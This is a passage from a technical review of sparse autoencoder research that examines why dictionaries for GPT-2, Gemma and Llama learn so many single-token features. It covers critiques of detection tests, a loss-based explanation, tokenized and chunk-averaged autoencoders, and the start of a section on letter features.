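| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% |

So only 1.4 per cent of all GPT-2's features pass as firing on a word or a fragment at that setting, not 17.2 per cent. The figure of 1.48 per cent for complete words is less misleading than it looks, because 331 of the 364 features are in layer 0, where they make up 1.35 per cent of the dictionary. There is no such breakdown for the 4,227 features that pass for words or fragments. If they are just as concentrated in layer 0, they make up about 16 per cent of its dictionary and very little of any other layer's.

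Requiring a leading space removes more than nine features in ten. Many of these will be for word fragments, but the rule also removes features for punctuation, digits and words that usually start a line. The drop from 17.2 to 1.48 per cent therefore does not cleanly measure how many features are for fragments.

Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35 to 45 per cent of features in res-jb mostly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70 per cent reconstruct common pairs. Correcting the denominator widens the disagreement with Cho and colleagues. The gap is especially large in layer 8, where one feature among 24,576 counts as single-token under the activation test, whereas Dooms and Wilhelm found nine among the first 21 in what appears to be the same dictionary.

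Features for "told" and "example" must therefore fail some part of the activation test, most likely the gap. Suppose a feature's 20 strongest activations are all on " told", in 20 different passages. Its purity is 1, the maximum. But if the top two activations are 9.0 and 8.8, its gap is only 0.02. To reach 0.3, the feature would have to activate much more strongly on one occurrence of " told" than on all the others, and there's no reason a good "told" feature should do that. This explanation assumes that the list of 20 can contain the same token more than once, which the purity formula allows.

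For the middle of GPT-2, 35 to 45 per cent is probably the better estimate of the share of features that mainly follow one common token. That estimate comes from a lenient test, but it is consistent with the hand labels. The 1.48 per cent figure is better understood as a count of features that meet a narrow definition, most of them in one unusual layer.

### Is a gap of 0.3 conservative?

Cho and colleagues describe their cut-offs as conservative, partly on the basis of a comparison with chance. They model chance with a Dirichlet distribution, which splits a fixed total at random among a set of items, here 20 tokens. The 99th percentile of the gap under this distribution is 0.77, and they note that their cut-off of 0.3 is well below it.

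But this counts against the claim, because a cut-off that guards against chance has to be above most of the values that arise by chance. If 1 per cent of random splits have a gap above 0.77, many more have a gap above 0.3.

It's possible to work out how many for the flat Dirichlet distribution, in which every split is equally likely. Splitting a total this way is equivalent to drawing 20 independent values from an exponential distribution and dividing each by their sum, and the division doesn't affect the gap. The probability that the gap is at least $g$ is then

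$$P(\text{gap} \ge g) = \prod_{j=2}^{20} \frac{j}{\,j + g/(1-g)\,}$$

which is about 0.35 for $g = 0.3$. So roughly a third of random splits would pass. The 99th percentile of the flat version is about 0.68 rather than 0.77, so the researchers probably used a more uneven distribution, and that would let even more through.

The test as a whole is still strict because of the purity and leading-space criteria. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one word is very unlikely to fill 12 of 20 places by chance. The Dirichlet comparison doesn't cover this because it concerns the sizes of the activations, not which words they fall on.

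The automatic labels on Neuronpedia give the test some independent support. The label contains the feature's top token for 64 per cent of the features that pass, but for only 8 per cent of the rest. For features that pass at the strictest setting in the table above, it rises to 81 per cent. This suggests that the features that pass are mostly token-level. It doesn't show how many token-level features the test misses, and the result for layer 8 suggests that it misses a lot.

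### Layers

In GPT-2 small, the number of features that pass the activation test falls from 331 in layer 0 to 17 in layer 1 and 4 in layer 2, and no later layer has more than 3. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents each token's identity at the start, before attention brings in information from other positions.

The concentration may be even less surprising than that. Dooms and Wilhelm describe the layer 8 dictionary as "resid_pre", meaning it reads the residual stream just before the layer. If the other dictionaries do the same, the layer 0 dictionary reads the token's embedding plus GPT-2's vector for its position, before any layer has added information about neighbouring words. Every feature in that dictionary would then be token-level, except any that respond to position, yet only 1.35 per cent of the dictionary's features pass.

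Other measurements are consistent with this. About 87 per cent of layer 0 features have no counterpart in layer 1, even when a cosine similarity above 0.3 between decoder vectors counts as a match. Between layers 1 and 2, only 16 per cent lack a counterpart. The representation changes abruptly once the first layer has run, then much more slowly.

The breakdowns by layer for Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 can't be compared directly because they come from different tests. For the Gemma models, Cho and colleagues used the decoder test, which selects at most 1 per cent of the features in each layer, so no layer could stand out as layer 0 does in GPT-2. The single-token features it found in Gemma-2-2B are spread over all the layers, with no layer holding more than 6 per cent of them.

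The number of single-token features still varies by layer below the 1 per cent limit. Gemma-2-2B has 157 in layer 2, 51 in layer 19 and 101 in layer 25, its last. In Gemma-2-9B the count falls from 157 in layer 4 to 42 in layers 25 and 26, then rises to 141 in the last layer. Liu and Deng found a similar dip with their own criteria. The share of features that pass them is high in the first layers of both Gemma-2 models, lower in the middle and high again at the end.

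One possible explanation is that input features and output features are concentrated at opposite ends of the model, as they are in Llama-3.1-8B. With the encoder projection, the share of Llama's features that pass is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. With the decoder projection, the share is close to zero at the start and above 50 per cent in the last layer. The two curves cross at layer 11, where both are below 1 per cent.

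Gemma's U-shape may combine the same two groups, with input features in the early layers and output features in the late ones. The projections can't separate them because Gemma uses the same matrix for its input and output vocabularies, and its features' encoder and decoder vectors point in similar directions (the average cosine is about 0.8 in most layers of Gemma-2-9B). If this explanation is right, the rise in the late layers comes from features that predict one token rather than features that fire on one.

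In GPT-2, features that respond to context gradually replace token-level features from the early layers to the later ones. Dooms and Wilhelm observed that single tokens activate features mostly in the early layers and pairs of tokens mostly in the later ones.

### Dictionary size

When Bricken and colleagues trained larger dictionaries on the same model, they found that one broad feature was often replaced by several narrower ones, which they call feature splitting. For example, one base64 feature becomes three in a larger dictionary, and many more in a dictionary with 16,384 features.

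They traced these changes by comparing when features fire. For each pair of features from different dictionaries, they computed the similarity of the two features' activations on the tokens where the first fires, then on the tokens where the second fires, and kept the higher value. They counted a value above about 0.4 as a link. They linked three features for technical writing in the smallest dictionary to more specific ones in the larger dictionaries. The links don't form a tree, because some features merge as well as split.

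Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model has some ideal set of features, many of which fall into groups with very similar directions. A dictionary too small to hold them all would return one feature for each group. A larger one would split the groups and get closer to the ideal set. If they are right, a small dictionary is coarse rather than wrong, and the correct number of token-level features depends on the dictionary size.

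They explained the single-token features in their smallest dictionary the same way. A feature that fires on every " P" seemed a waste of the MLP, since the model can predict what usually follows " P" without it. In larger dictionaries they found many " P" features, each for a different context and with different effects on the prediction, which the small dictionary had apparently merged. If so, token-in-context features should increasingly replace single-token features as the dictionary grows.

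In GPT-2, by contrast, features become more token-specific as the dictionary grows. Dooms and Wilhelm ran single tokens through layer 8 dictionaries of increasing size. Features in the small dictionaries responded to many different tokens, while more of those in the largest responded to specific tokens. Cho and colleagues found that the share of single-token features rose from 0.8 per cent to 1.48 per cent as the dictionary grew from 4 to 32 times the width of the residual stream. The share is roughly proportional to the dictionary size to the power 0.3. Since the dictionary is also eight times larger, the number of single-token features grows about fifteenfold, from around 25 to 364.

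Both results could be correct if the effect depends on how common the token is. Even a dictionary of 512 features can include one for a very common token such as " P", so when the dictionary grows, that feature splits into features for different contexts. A rarer word such as "Gordon" shares a feature with other words in a small dictionary and gets its own in a large one. Following individual tokens through dictionaries of several sizes would test this. The existing results can't settle the question because the two lines of work differ in too many other ways. For example, one used the MLP of a one-layer model and the other used the residual stream of GPT-2.

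There is some evidence that a token's frequency affects whether it gets a single-token feature. In layer 0 of GPT-2, 66.5 per cent of the single-token features are for tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in frequency, compared with 26.7 per cent of the other features. Only 5.7 per cent are for the thousand most common tokens, compared with 20.4 per cent of the others. Cho and colleagues suggest that the model handles very common words with features that depend on context. But if layer 0 contains only embeddings, those features would have no context to use, so there must be another reason why few features for common words pass the test in that layer.

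### Model size

Cho and colleagues report that single-token features become rarer in larger models, falling from 1.48 per cent of features in GPT-2 small to 0.47 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. They fit a power law to these three points, in which the share falls by about two thirds for every tenfold increase in parameters, but they warn that three points can't establish the form of the trend.

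GPT-2 adds little to the comparison because its tokenizer, training data, dictionary size and type of autoencoder all differ from Gemma's. The two Gemma models have the same tokenizer and the same number of features per layer, and the researchers regard them as the cleanest comparison.

The published figures add up features from 12, 26 and 42 layers but divide by the number of features in a single layer, so a model with more layers gets a higher figure for the same density of features. Dividing by the number of features in all layers gives about 0.12, 0.02 and 0.003 per cent, a steeper decline than the published one.

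More seriously, the researchers seem to have mixed their two tests. For layer 0 alone, they give 1.35, 0.50 and 0.01 per cent for the three models. The 0.50 per cent for Gemma-2-2B can't be right alongside 0.47 per cent for all its layers, since both figures have the same denominator and the total includes layer 0. But 0.50 per cent matches the decoder test, which finds 82 features out of 16,384 in that layer. The GPT-2 figure, however, comes from the activation test.

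The threefold decline between the two Gemma models depends on the activation test, and most of it disappears when the decoder test is used on both. By the decoder test, 0.62 per cent of features across all layers of the 2B model are single-token, compared with 0.55 per cent for the 9B model. In layer 0 the rates are 0.50 and 0.46 per cent. These similar rates aren't good evidence that the share stays constant, because the test has a ceiling of 1 per cent per layer, which would hide most differences.

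The similar averages from Liu and Deng, 24.0 and 25.6 per cent, don't show whether model size affects the share of single-token features. Their cut-offs come from the median of a layer in each model, which removes any overall difference between the two models. Larger models may well have a smaller share, especially when a dictionary of the same size has to cover a richer set of activations, but we can't estimate the size of the effect from these averages.

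### Training recipe

The largest reported difference is between two collections of autoencoders. Cho and colleagues found that the share of single-token features was 46 times as high in GemmaScope's dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B as in LlamaScope's for Llama-3.1-8B. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, a conference abstract that appears to describe an earlier version of this research, reports the 46-fold difference for layer 0 and links it to the training objective, which is JumpReLU for GemmaScope and TopK for LlamaScope. The later paper doesn't attribute the difference to the training method alone.

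The ratio of 46 between GemmaScope and LlamaScope probably depends on very few features. In a GemmaScope layer of 16,384 features, 0.14 per cent is about 23 features. In a LlamaScope layer of 32,768, a single feature is 0.003 per cent. Dividing 23/16,384 by 1/32,768 gives exactly 46. If the ratio was calculated this way, finding a second feature in Llama would have halved it.

The activation test may also be unreliable on LlamaScope. Its developers trained the autoencoders with TopK and then converted them to JumpReLU, which changes the distribution of activations. Cho and colleagues say this is why the test detects almost no token-level features there. They report gaps of up to 0.76 in GemmaScope but only up to 0.17 in LlamaScope. A feature with a gap of 0.17 fails the test even if it reliably follows one word.

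The decoder test avoids this problem and reduces the difference between the models from 46-fold to twofold. It finds that 0.55 per cent of features are single-token in Gemma-2-9B and 0.27 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. All 2,872 of the single-token features it finds in Llama fired on their expected token at least once in 4,096 passages. This is a weak check, but it shows that they aren't all artefacts of the weights. The table gives the share of single-token features in selected layers, as measured by the decoder test.

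| Layer | Gemma-2-9B (GemmaScope) | Llama-3.1-8B (LlamaScope) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46% | 0.85% |
| 1 | 0.64% | 1.00% |
| 4 | 0.96% | 0.89% |
| 8 | 0.86% | 0.16% |
| 20 | 0.32% | 0.12% |
| Last | 0.86% | 0.003% |

In layer 0, LlamaScope's share of token-level features is nearly twice GemmaScope's, although the abstract reports a 46-fold advantage for GemmaScope there. LlamaScope falls behind only in later layers. The decoder test compares features with the input embeddings, but Liu and Deng's projections show that Llama's late features line up with a separate output matrix. A good part of the remaining twofold difference may therefore come from comparing those features with the wrong matrix.

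Comparing different autoencoders on the same language model is a better way to isolate the effect of the recipe. For Gemma-2-2B, the decoder test gives similar figures for GemmaScope (0.62 per cent) and a collection of BatchTopK dictionaries (0.56 per cent). For Gemma-3-1B, it gives 0.75 per cent and 0.28 per cent, a larger ratio than between Gemma-2-9B and Llama, even though the model and tokenizer are held constant. The BatchTopK dictionaries have twice as many features per layer, so the activation function isn't the only difference.

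Cho and colleagues also compared eight types of autoencoder in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Most scored between 0.92 and 0.99 per cent, and the researchers concluded that the activation function makes little difference in the middle layers. But the test can't exceed 1 per cent, so any dictionary with plenty of single-token features would score nearly the same. A GemmaScope dictionary four times as large scored 1.00 per cent. The comparison is informative only for Gated, at 0.38 per cent, and P-Anneal, at 0.42 per cent, which seem to produce fewer features that point clearly at one token's embedding.

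## Why sparse autoencoders learn so many token-level features

ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders limit the number of active features in different ways, but all are trained to reconstruct the model's activations one token at a time with as little squared error as possible. This objective explains much of why so many features follow a single word, and researchers have tested that explanation by changing the objective.

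### What a feature is worth to the loss

The training loss is an average over token positions. Suppose that a pattern in the text, such as the word "lock", adds a fixed direction to the activation vector with strength $a$, and that it occurs at a fraction $p$ of positions. If no feature covers this direction, each occurrence adds $a^2$ to the squared error. A feature that points in the same direction (with a decoder vector of length 1) and has activation $f$ changes the cost of each occurrence to

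$$(a - f)^2 + \alpha f .$$

The first term is the error that remains and the second is the sparsity penalty. The total is lowest at $f = a - \alpha/2$, which is why activations in a ReLU autoencoder come out somewhat too small. Subtracting this minimum from $a^2$ and multiplying by the frequency gives the average saving:

$$S = p\,(a - \alpha/2)^2 .$$

If $a$ is below $\alpha/2$, the penalty outweighs any error the feature could remove, so the loss is lowest when the feature stays off, and the feature doesn't reduce it. The only properties of a pattern in the formula are its frequency and strength.

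The table applies the formula to three invented patterns, with $\alpha = 2$.

| Pattern | Share of positions | Strength $a$ | Average error without a feature | Average saving $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common word | 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| A rare abstract idea | 1 in 50,000 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.0016 |
| A faint signal of the topic | 1 in 20 | 0.9 | 0.041 | 0 |

Each time it occurs, the abstract idea causes over six times as much squared error as the word (100 against 16). But the word is fifty times as common, so its feature saves more than five times as much in total. For the two features to save the same amount, the idea would need a strength of about 22, which would make its squared error roughly thirty times the word's.

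The topic signal causes the most error of the three, yet a feature for it would increase the loss, because the sparsity penalty would exceed the reduction in error at every position. A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty, but stronger features would usually take the $k$ available places. The objective therefore discourages features for abstract patterns that are rare or spread thinly over a long stretch of text.

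Real abstract patterns can be both common and strong, and the formula assumes that no other feature already covers part of the same direction. The formula also explains why rarer words often share a feature. Three words that each occur once in 30,000 tokens are together as common as one word that occurs once in 10,000, so one feature for what their vectors have in common may be worth learning even if three separate features are not. Dooms and Wilhelm describe this arrangement in GPT-2, where the most common tokens each have their own feature and less common ones share a feature with tokens of similar meaning. The feature for "weeks", "months" and "years" is probably an example.

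Common tokens can also be worth more than one feature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) analyses what happens when a model's feature is not a single direction but a manifold, a set of vectors that vary in several directions. Each extra dictionary entry then removes a little more of that feature's error. Let the $i$-th most common feature have a frequency $p_i$ proportional to $i^{-(1+s)}$, and let its error with $n_i$ entries be proportional to $n_i^{-\beta}$. The allocation with the lowest total error is

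$$n_i \propto p_i^{\,1/(1+\beta)} .$$

If $\beta$ is smaller than $s$, the most common features take up a fixed share of the dictionary however large it grows, and the number of features with at least one entry grows more slowly than the dictionary. For example, with $s = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a dictionary sixteen times as large covers only eight times as many features.

The model's states at "the" could well form a manifold of this kind, since they vary with the surrounding text. If so, learning a hundred features for "the" could be a good way for a large dictionary to reduce the loss, even while many rarer patterns have no feature. This is an extrapolation from an analysis of features in general.

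### Does frequency really decide?

The saving formula describes a dictionary at the end of ideal training, but frequency also affects how fast each feature is learned. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) points out that for an isolated feature active with probability $\rho$, the average gradient on its decoder vector is proportional to $\rho$. In the invented example, the abstract idea's feature would get a fiftieth of the average gradient that the word's feature gets. Over 300 million training tokens, the word appears 300,000 times and the idea 6,000 times. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the steps for each parameter, which should narrow the gap in practice.

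*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) tests the role of frequency by changing how the loss combines examples. Compared with the ordinary average, a tilted loss, which gives more weight to the examples with the largest errors, lowered the reconstruction error on rare tokens and produced more features specialised in rare concepts. This is good evidence that averaging favours common concepts. It is weaker evidence about abstraction, because a rare concept can be a rare word, and a dictionary that covers more rare words still has many token-level features.

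The frequency account only partly fits the counts of single-token features. Cho and colleagues compared the frequencies of the tokens that have such features with three allocation rules: equal numbers in every frequency band, numbers in proportion to token frequency, and the same distribution as the other features. The data clearly don't fit any of the three. The saving formula doesn't imply any of these rules either. It does imply that the most common tokens should get features first, but few of the thousand most common tokens have a feature that passes the activation test. This shortage may be partly an artefact of the test.

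### Why the last few tokens matter so much

The formula shows that sparse autoencoders favor strong, frequent patterns, but not that tokens are such patterns. Two observations by Dooms and Wilhelm provide evidence that they are.

The first reason is that GPT-2's activations depend mostly on the last few tokens. When GPT-2 small was run on only the last three tokens of a text, its vector at the final position was generally a good approximation of the one it produced from the whole text, in every layer.

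They also took 38,000 prompts of 128 tokens and compared the vector at the end of each prompt with the vectors the model computes for single tokens on their own. In every model and layer they tested, more than a fifth of the prompt vectors were closest to the vector for the prompt's own last token or a near-identical one, such as the same word with a capital. This was true even for Gemma 2B, whose vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. The ranking is better evidence than the raw similarity, because vectors in a residual stream often share a large common component that makes them similar whatever the text.

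Vectors computed from the last few tokens approximate the model's real activations well in squared error, which the autoencoder is trained to reduce. But in a longer post on the same work, Dooms and Wilhelm stress that the model predicts the next token less well from these vectors than from the real ones. The earlier text therefore makes a small difference in squared error that is important for prediction.

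The second observation is that some short sequences of tokens are far more common than others. In OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, Dooms and Wilhelm found about 2,000 short sequences that are potentially over a million times as common as an arbitrary one. The autoencoder trains on every position, so it trains on the common sequences that much more often. Dooms and Wilhelm compare this to class imbalance, in which a classifier trained mostly on one class does badly on the others.

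The explanation depends on both observations. In training texts of 256 tokens, only one position in 256 has exactly one token of context, so the autoencoder seldom trains on the vector for a token on its own. But if the vector at "of the" is nearly the same on every web page, the autoencoder effectively trains on a huge number of near-copies of it. By contrast, a pattern such as a character changing her mind is rare, and its effect is added to vectors that differ widely because they come from different words.

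If this account is right, autoencoders should reconstruct common tokens more accurately. In layers 5, 8 and 11 of res-jb, the error on single tokens falls as their frequency rises, and fewer features are active on common tokens. A weaker version of this trend appears among the 92,000 most common pairs of tokens, including " of the" and " in the". Dooms and Wilhelm think this is because common pairs consist of common tokens, which the dictionary already covers. These are correlations, and common words might be easier to reconstruct for some other reason, so experiments that change the training give better evidence.

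### Giving every token its own vector

If token-level features exist because they remove error, they should mostly disappear once something else removes that error. Dooms and Wilhelm tested this with the tokenized SAE, which adds a lookup table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{w}_t ,$$

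where $\mathbf{w}_t$ is the vector for the current token $t$. At " told", for example, the table adds the same vector every time, and the features only have to supply the difference between that vector and the actual activation.

The encoder is unchanged and still receives the whole activation, including everything in it about the current token. A "told" feature could therefore form as easily as before, but it would add very little to the reconstruction. The experiment is a fairly clean test because it reduces the reward for learning token-level features without removing the information they depend on.

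Each token's vector in the table starts as a scaled-down copy of the activation the model produces for that token alone, and training then adjusts it. The table needs a much higher learning rate than the rest of the autoencoder because each vector changes only when its token appears.

For layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 12,288 features and about 300 million training tokens, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25 per cent fewer active features (like using 30 per token instead of 40). In a smaller trial on Pythia-1.4B, the table also reduced the increase in prediction loss caused by reconstruction in all three layers tested (from 0.076 to 0.045 in layer 12). So the effect isn't limited to GPT-2, although the Pythia autoencoders were trained on only 70 million tokens.

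Token-level features mostly disappeared in tokenized SAEs. Fewer than 5 per cent of the features in any tokenized SAE fire on a vocabulary token by itself, compared with 76 per cent in res-jb. The SAEs differ in size and in how they were trained, and the tokenized ones also have more dead features, which never activate. In layers 5 to 10, between 10 and 50 per cent of their features were dead. Dead features lower the token-level share a little, but they can't explain a drop this large.

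In a second measurement, Dooms and Wilhelm compared the tokenized autoencoder with an ordinary TopK autoencoder whose training was otherwise identical. For each feature, they took the text on which it fires most strongly and found the shortest ending that still produced 90 per cent of the activation. The ordinary autoencoder had more features that needed only the final token, while the tokenized one had more that needed at least three tokens.

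### Are the replacements more abstract?

The researchers also rated 20 features from each of five autoencoders without knowing which autoencoder each feature came from. They scored complexity on Anthropic's five-step scale, where 1 is a single token, and consistency on a scale where 5 means a feature never departs from its pattern.

| Autoencoder (GPT-2 small, layer 8) | Complexity | Consistency |
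|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| ReLU with lookup table | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| TopK with lookup table | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| res-jb | 2.5 | 4.1 |

Dooms and Wilhelm call these results preliminary because the sample is small. They don't give the spread of the scores, but if individual ratings vary by about 1.3 points, the mean of 20 is uncertain by about 0.3. The rise from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK would then be unlikely to be chance. The lead of 0.5 over res-jb, which has no lookup table, could easily be chance, so part of the apparent gain may reflect unusually simple features in the two ordinary autoencoders that the researchers trained for comparison.

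The lookup table in the ReLU version was mistakenly left untrained, but that version's complexity score still rose the most. This suggests that the model's response to a token in isolation is close enough to the table's ideal contents to make most single-token features unnecessary.

The features that take their place are often not very abstract. Dooms and Wilhelm categorised 26 features from the start of the tokenized TopK dictionary. Seventeen are still token-level, because they depend on part of a word or a short sequence, such as a unit of length after a number, "If" after punctuation, or "shown that" and "found that". Only one has an overall theme, movie storylines. Of the other eight, four activate too weakly to judge, two have no explanation, and two respond to repetition or to a series of names and punctuation marks.

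We would expect this from the loss argument. The table removes the error that the last token explains, and the largest remaining source of error is the last two or three tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the table to longer sequences, which would test whether the features then become even less tied to specific tokens.

One objection to the experiment is that the table makes the tokenized SAE much larger. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the table adds about four times as many vectors as the dictionary has features. A commenter on the post by Dooms and Wilhelm proposed comparing a tokenized SAE with an ordinary one that has as many features as the tokenized SAE has features and table entries combined. Dooms and Wilhelm haven't published that comparison with full training. They did report that a tokenized SAE with about 6,000 features reconstructs activations better than an ordinary one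 with about 49,000, though the larger one had trained on only 130 million tokens and was still improving slightly faster.

The objection matters less for explaining why token-level features arise than for claims that tokenized SAEs are more efficient. About a quarter of the features in the 49,000-feature dictionary resembled vectors in the lookup table, as did up to two thirds in smaller dictionaries. An ordinary autoencoder therefore seems to use a good part of its dictionary to build a rough version of the same table.

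### Averaging over a passage

A more drastic change is to train on the average of the model's activations over a stretch of text instead of on single tokens, as several recent autoencoders do. In a passage of 128 tokens, a word that occurs once contributes 1/128 of its vector to the average, so the common word in the invented example drops from a strength of 4 to about 0.03. If the faint topic signal is present at every position, it keeps its full strength of 0.9 and becomes the stronger of the two patterns.

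In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained autoencoders on the activations of a chat model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over each turn in a conversation. They compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which keeps what changes slowly along a signal and removes what changes quickly. In one example, the model wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged features include one for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the strongest features from an ordinary autoencoder concern only digits and arithmetic. The researchers picked their examples for contrast, but they also ran tests on 2,000 turns. Another language model was shown lists of feature labels from two of five configurations at a time and judged which list described a turn more completely. The turn-averaged list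 won 88 per cent of its comparisons.

Token-level labels were better at telling turns apart, because specific words are good for identifying a text even if they summarise it poorly. The judge matched a list of labels to the right text among ten 95.0 per cent of the time with labels from the ordinary autoencoder's most strongly activated features, and 73.9 per cent of the time with turn-averaged ones.

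*Beyond Token Scale*, which appeared in September 2026, measures the effect on the dictionary as a whole. The chunk-level autoencoders in *Beyond Token Scale* encode the average over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. The researchers trained them on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with 65,536 features and text containing a billion tokens. The simplest version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs the average it receives. For a chunk $A$ with average activation $\boldsymbol{\mu}_A$, it minimises

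$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}_A\,\lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A) - s\boldsymbol{\mu}_A \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the reconstruction and $s$ is a fixed scale, plus a small term that revives inactive features. Cross-Chunk goes further and predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk, which the model processes separately. Exact wording seldom carries over from one chunk to the next, but the subject usually does.

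To count the high-level features, the researchers drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary. For each feature, a language model read ten passages that strongly activated it, all from different documents. The feature counted as high-level if at least six passages shared a meaning or function and no surface rule, such as an exact word, fixed phrase, punctuation mark or named entity, was enough to explain the pattern.

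In the ordinary BatchTopK dictionary, 17.2 per cent of features passed, compared with 34.8 per cent for Mean-Chunk. With 1,000 features in each sample, the 95 per cent intervals are roughly 15 to 20 and 32 to 38 per cent, so sampling error can't account for the difference. A Temporal SAE, which still reconstructs single tokens but encourages some of its features to behave similarly on neighbouring tokens, scored 16.8 per cent. Encouraging smoother features therefore barely changed the pass rate when the autoencoder still had to reconstruct each token.

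### What the census can't show

The other 82.8 per cent of the BatchTopK features are not all token-level. They also include features with no visible pattern and features for a person or place, even if those respond to many different ways of referring to that person or place. The census measures only the share of high-level features, so the share of token-level features could be much lower than 82.8 per cent.

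The procedure also favours autoencoders that encode whole passages. The judge isn't given activation values, so it apparently has to find the pattern without knowing where in a passage the feature fired. This works well for a feature that responds to a passage's average, but poorly for one that fires on a particular comma. The standard is also lower for meaning than for form, since the judge's instructions require a surface rule to explain at least eight of the ten passages and a meaning only six.

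The results also do not transfer directly to small models. Qwen3.5-9B is about 70 times as large as GPT-2 small, and the census covers only one layer. The ordinary and chunk-level autoencoders used the same text, but averaging turns a billion token vectors into about five million chunk vectors, so the chunk-level autoencoders also had far fewer training examples.

A test on reasoning in *Beyond Token Scale* has a similar bias. The researchers looked for a feature that detects backtracking, where someone revises a plan, and then rewrote the passages without cue words such as "wait". Mean-Chunk's feature still detected 66 per cent of the rewritten passages, while the features from the two token-level autoencoders each detected under 5 per cent. This shows that the selected token-level features relied on particular words. But the rewriting specifically removed words that had activated those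 features, which put them at a disadvantage in the test.

Even so, averaging didn't produce a mostly abstract dictionary, since nearly two thirds of the Mean-Chunk features failed the census. A chunk's average still contains traces of its vocabulary and formatting, and reconstructing them reduces the autoencoder's error.

### By-product or true record

Token-level features may be a by-product of the training objective. The autoencoder minimises squared error on an unbalanced sample of text, so its features would reflect the statistics of that sample more than the workings of the model. Dooms and Wilhelm lean towards this view. Alternatively, the features may accurately describe the activations, which contain a great deal of information about the current token. A method that left out this information would then misdescribe the model.

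The second view is right about the activations. In layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2, Dooms and Wilhelm compared the vector at the end of an arbitrary prompt with the vectors in the trained lookup table. The most similar one belonged to the prompt's last token between 88 and 98 per cent of the time. The turn-averaged autoencoder, which lacks this information, reconstructs single tokens poorly. Der and colleagues measured its error at 1.799, on a scale where predicting all zeros would score 1, compared with 0.162 for an ordinary autoencoder. Part of that error probably comes from unfamiliar input, since the turn-averaged encoder had trained only on averages.

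Token information can also be part of a more complex feature. Features for a phrase such as "Golden Gate Bridge" normally fire on each of the three words in context. When Dooms and Wilhelm removed each token's direction entirely from the encoder's input, these features tended not to fire directly on those words, which made the features harder to interpret.

But the presence of token information doesn't determine how many features represent it. The tokenized SAE has hardly any single-token features in its dictionary, yet it reconstructs the same activations at least as well as an ordinary SAE, because its lookup table holds the token information. So if 40 per cent of a dictionary's features follow single tokens, that reflects how the autoencoder allocates its features, and doesn't mean that 40 per cent of what the model represents is token identity.

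The token-by-token objective constrains the dictionary only loosely, because two dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations almost equally well and still differ in how much their features track the surface of the text. Der and colleagues trained a nested autoencoder in which half the features also have to reconstruct the average activation of each turn. Its error on single tokens was 0.167, compared with 0.162 for the ordinary autoencoder, and its features recovered some of the high-level properties that the ordinary one missed, including the wrong answer to the digit puzzle.

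The model seems to use at least some of these directions, so the by-product view goes too far if it implies otherwise. Cho and colleagues found that deleting single-token features usually makes the model less likely to predict the token in question, which would be surprising if the features reflected only the statistics of the training text. Squared error can't show whether the model uses a direction, because it doesn't measure what later layers do with the activations. Finding a token-level feature is also weak evidence that the model learned anything, since autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights produce them too.

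## Letter features and the words they miss

The training loss also explains a common fault in letter features. A feature that seems to fire on every word starting with S often doesn't fire on some of them, such as "short", because a feature for that particular word already encodes its first letter. Researchers call this absorption, and it makes the label "words starting with S" less reliable than it looks.

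### How a model can represent spelling

Kaushal and Mahowald's *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) examined how models learn spelling from their training text. Frequent words sometimes appear with their letters spaced out, as in "t h e", and the tokenizer then gives each letter its own token. A token's embedding also reflects the words it tends to occur with, which gives some clues to its spelling. Their classifier, using embeddings from the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, detected a token's first letter 95.2 per cent of the time and its second letter 94.5 per cent. Alphabetical lists would mostly teach first letters, so the small difference suggests that they aren't the main source of spelling information. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021) introduced a network that tries to spell a whole token from its embedding, one letter at a time.

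These classifiers are neural networks with nonlinear layers, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes a single weighted sum for each feature. A feature can therefore detect a letter only if the letter is represented along one direction in the vector. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) could not extract characters from token embeddings with a linear classifier and had to use a three-layer network. Letter features are more likely to be found in the residual stream, because the model's layers can transform the embedding into a form where letters are easier to read linearly.

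To find out whether a letter has a direction there, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$:

$$P(\text{starts with S}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_S \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_S)$$

The vector $\mathbf{w}_S$ is the candidate direction for S, $b_S$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe is accurate on tokens outside its training set, the first letter can be read from a single direction at that layer.

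First letters suit this test because every word has exactly one. A classifier that predicts whether a token contains an "e" anywhere can do fairly well just by detecting long tokens, as *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* points out.

### The first-letter task

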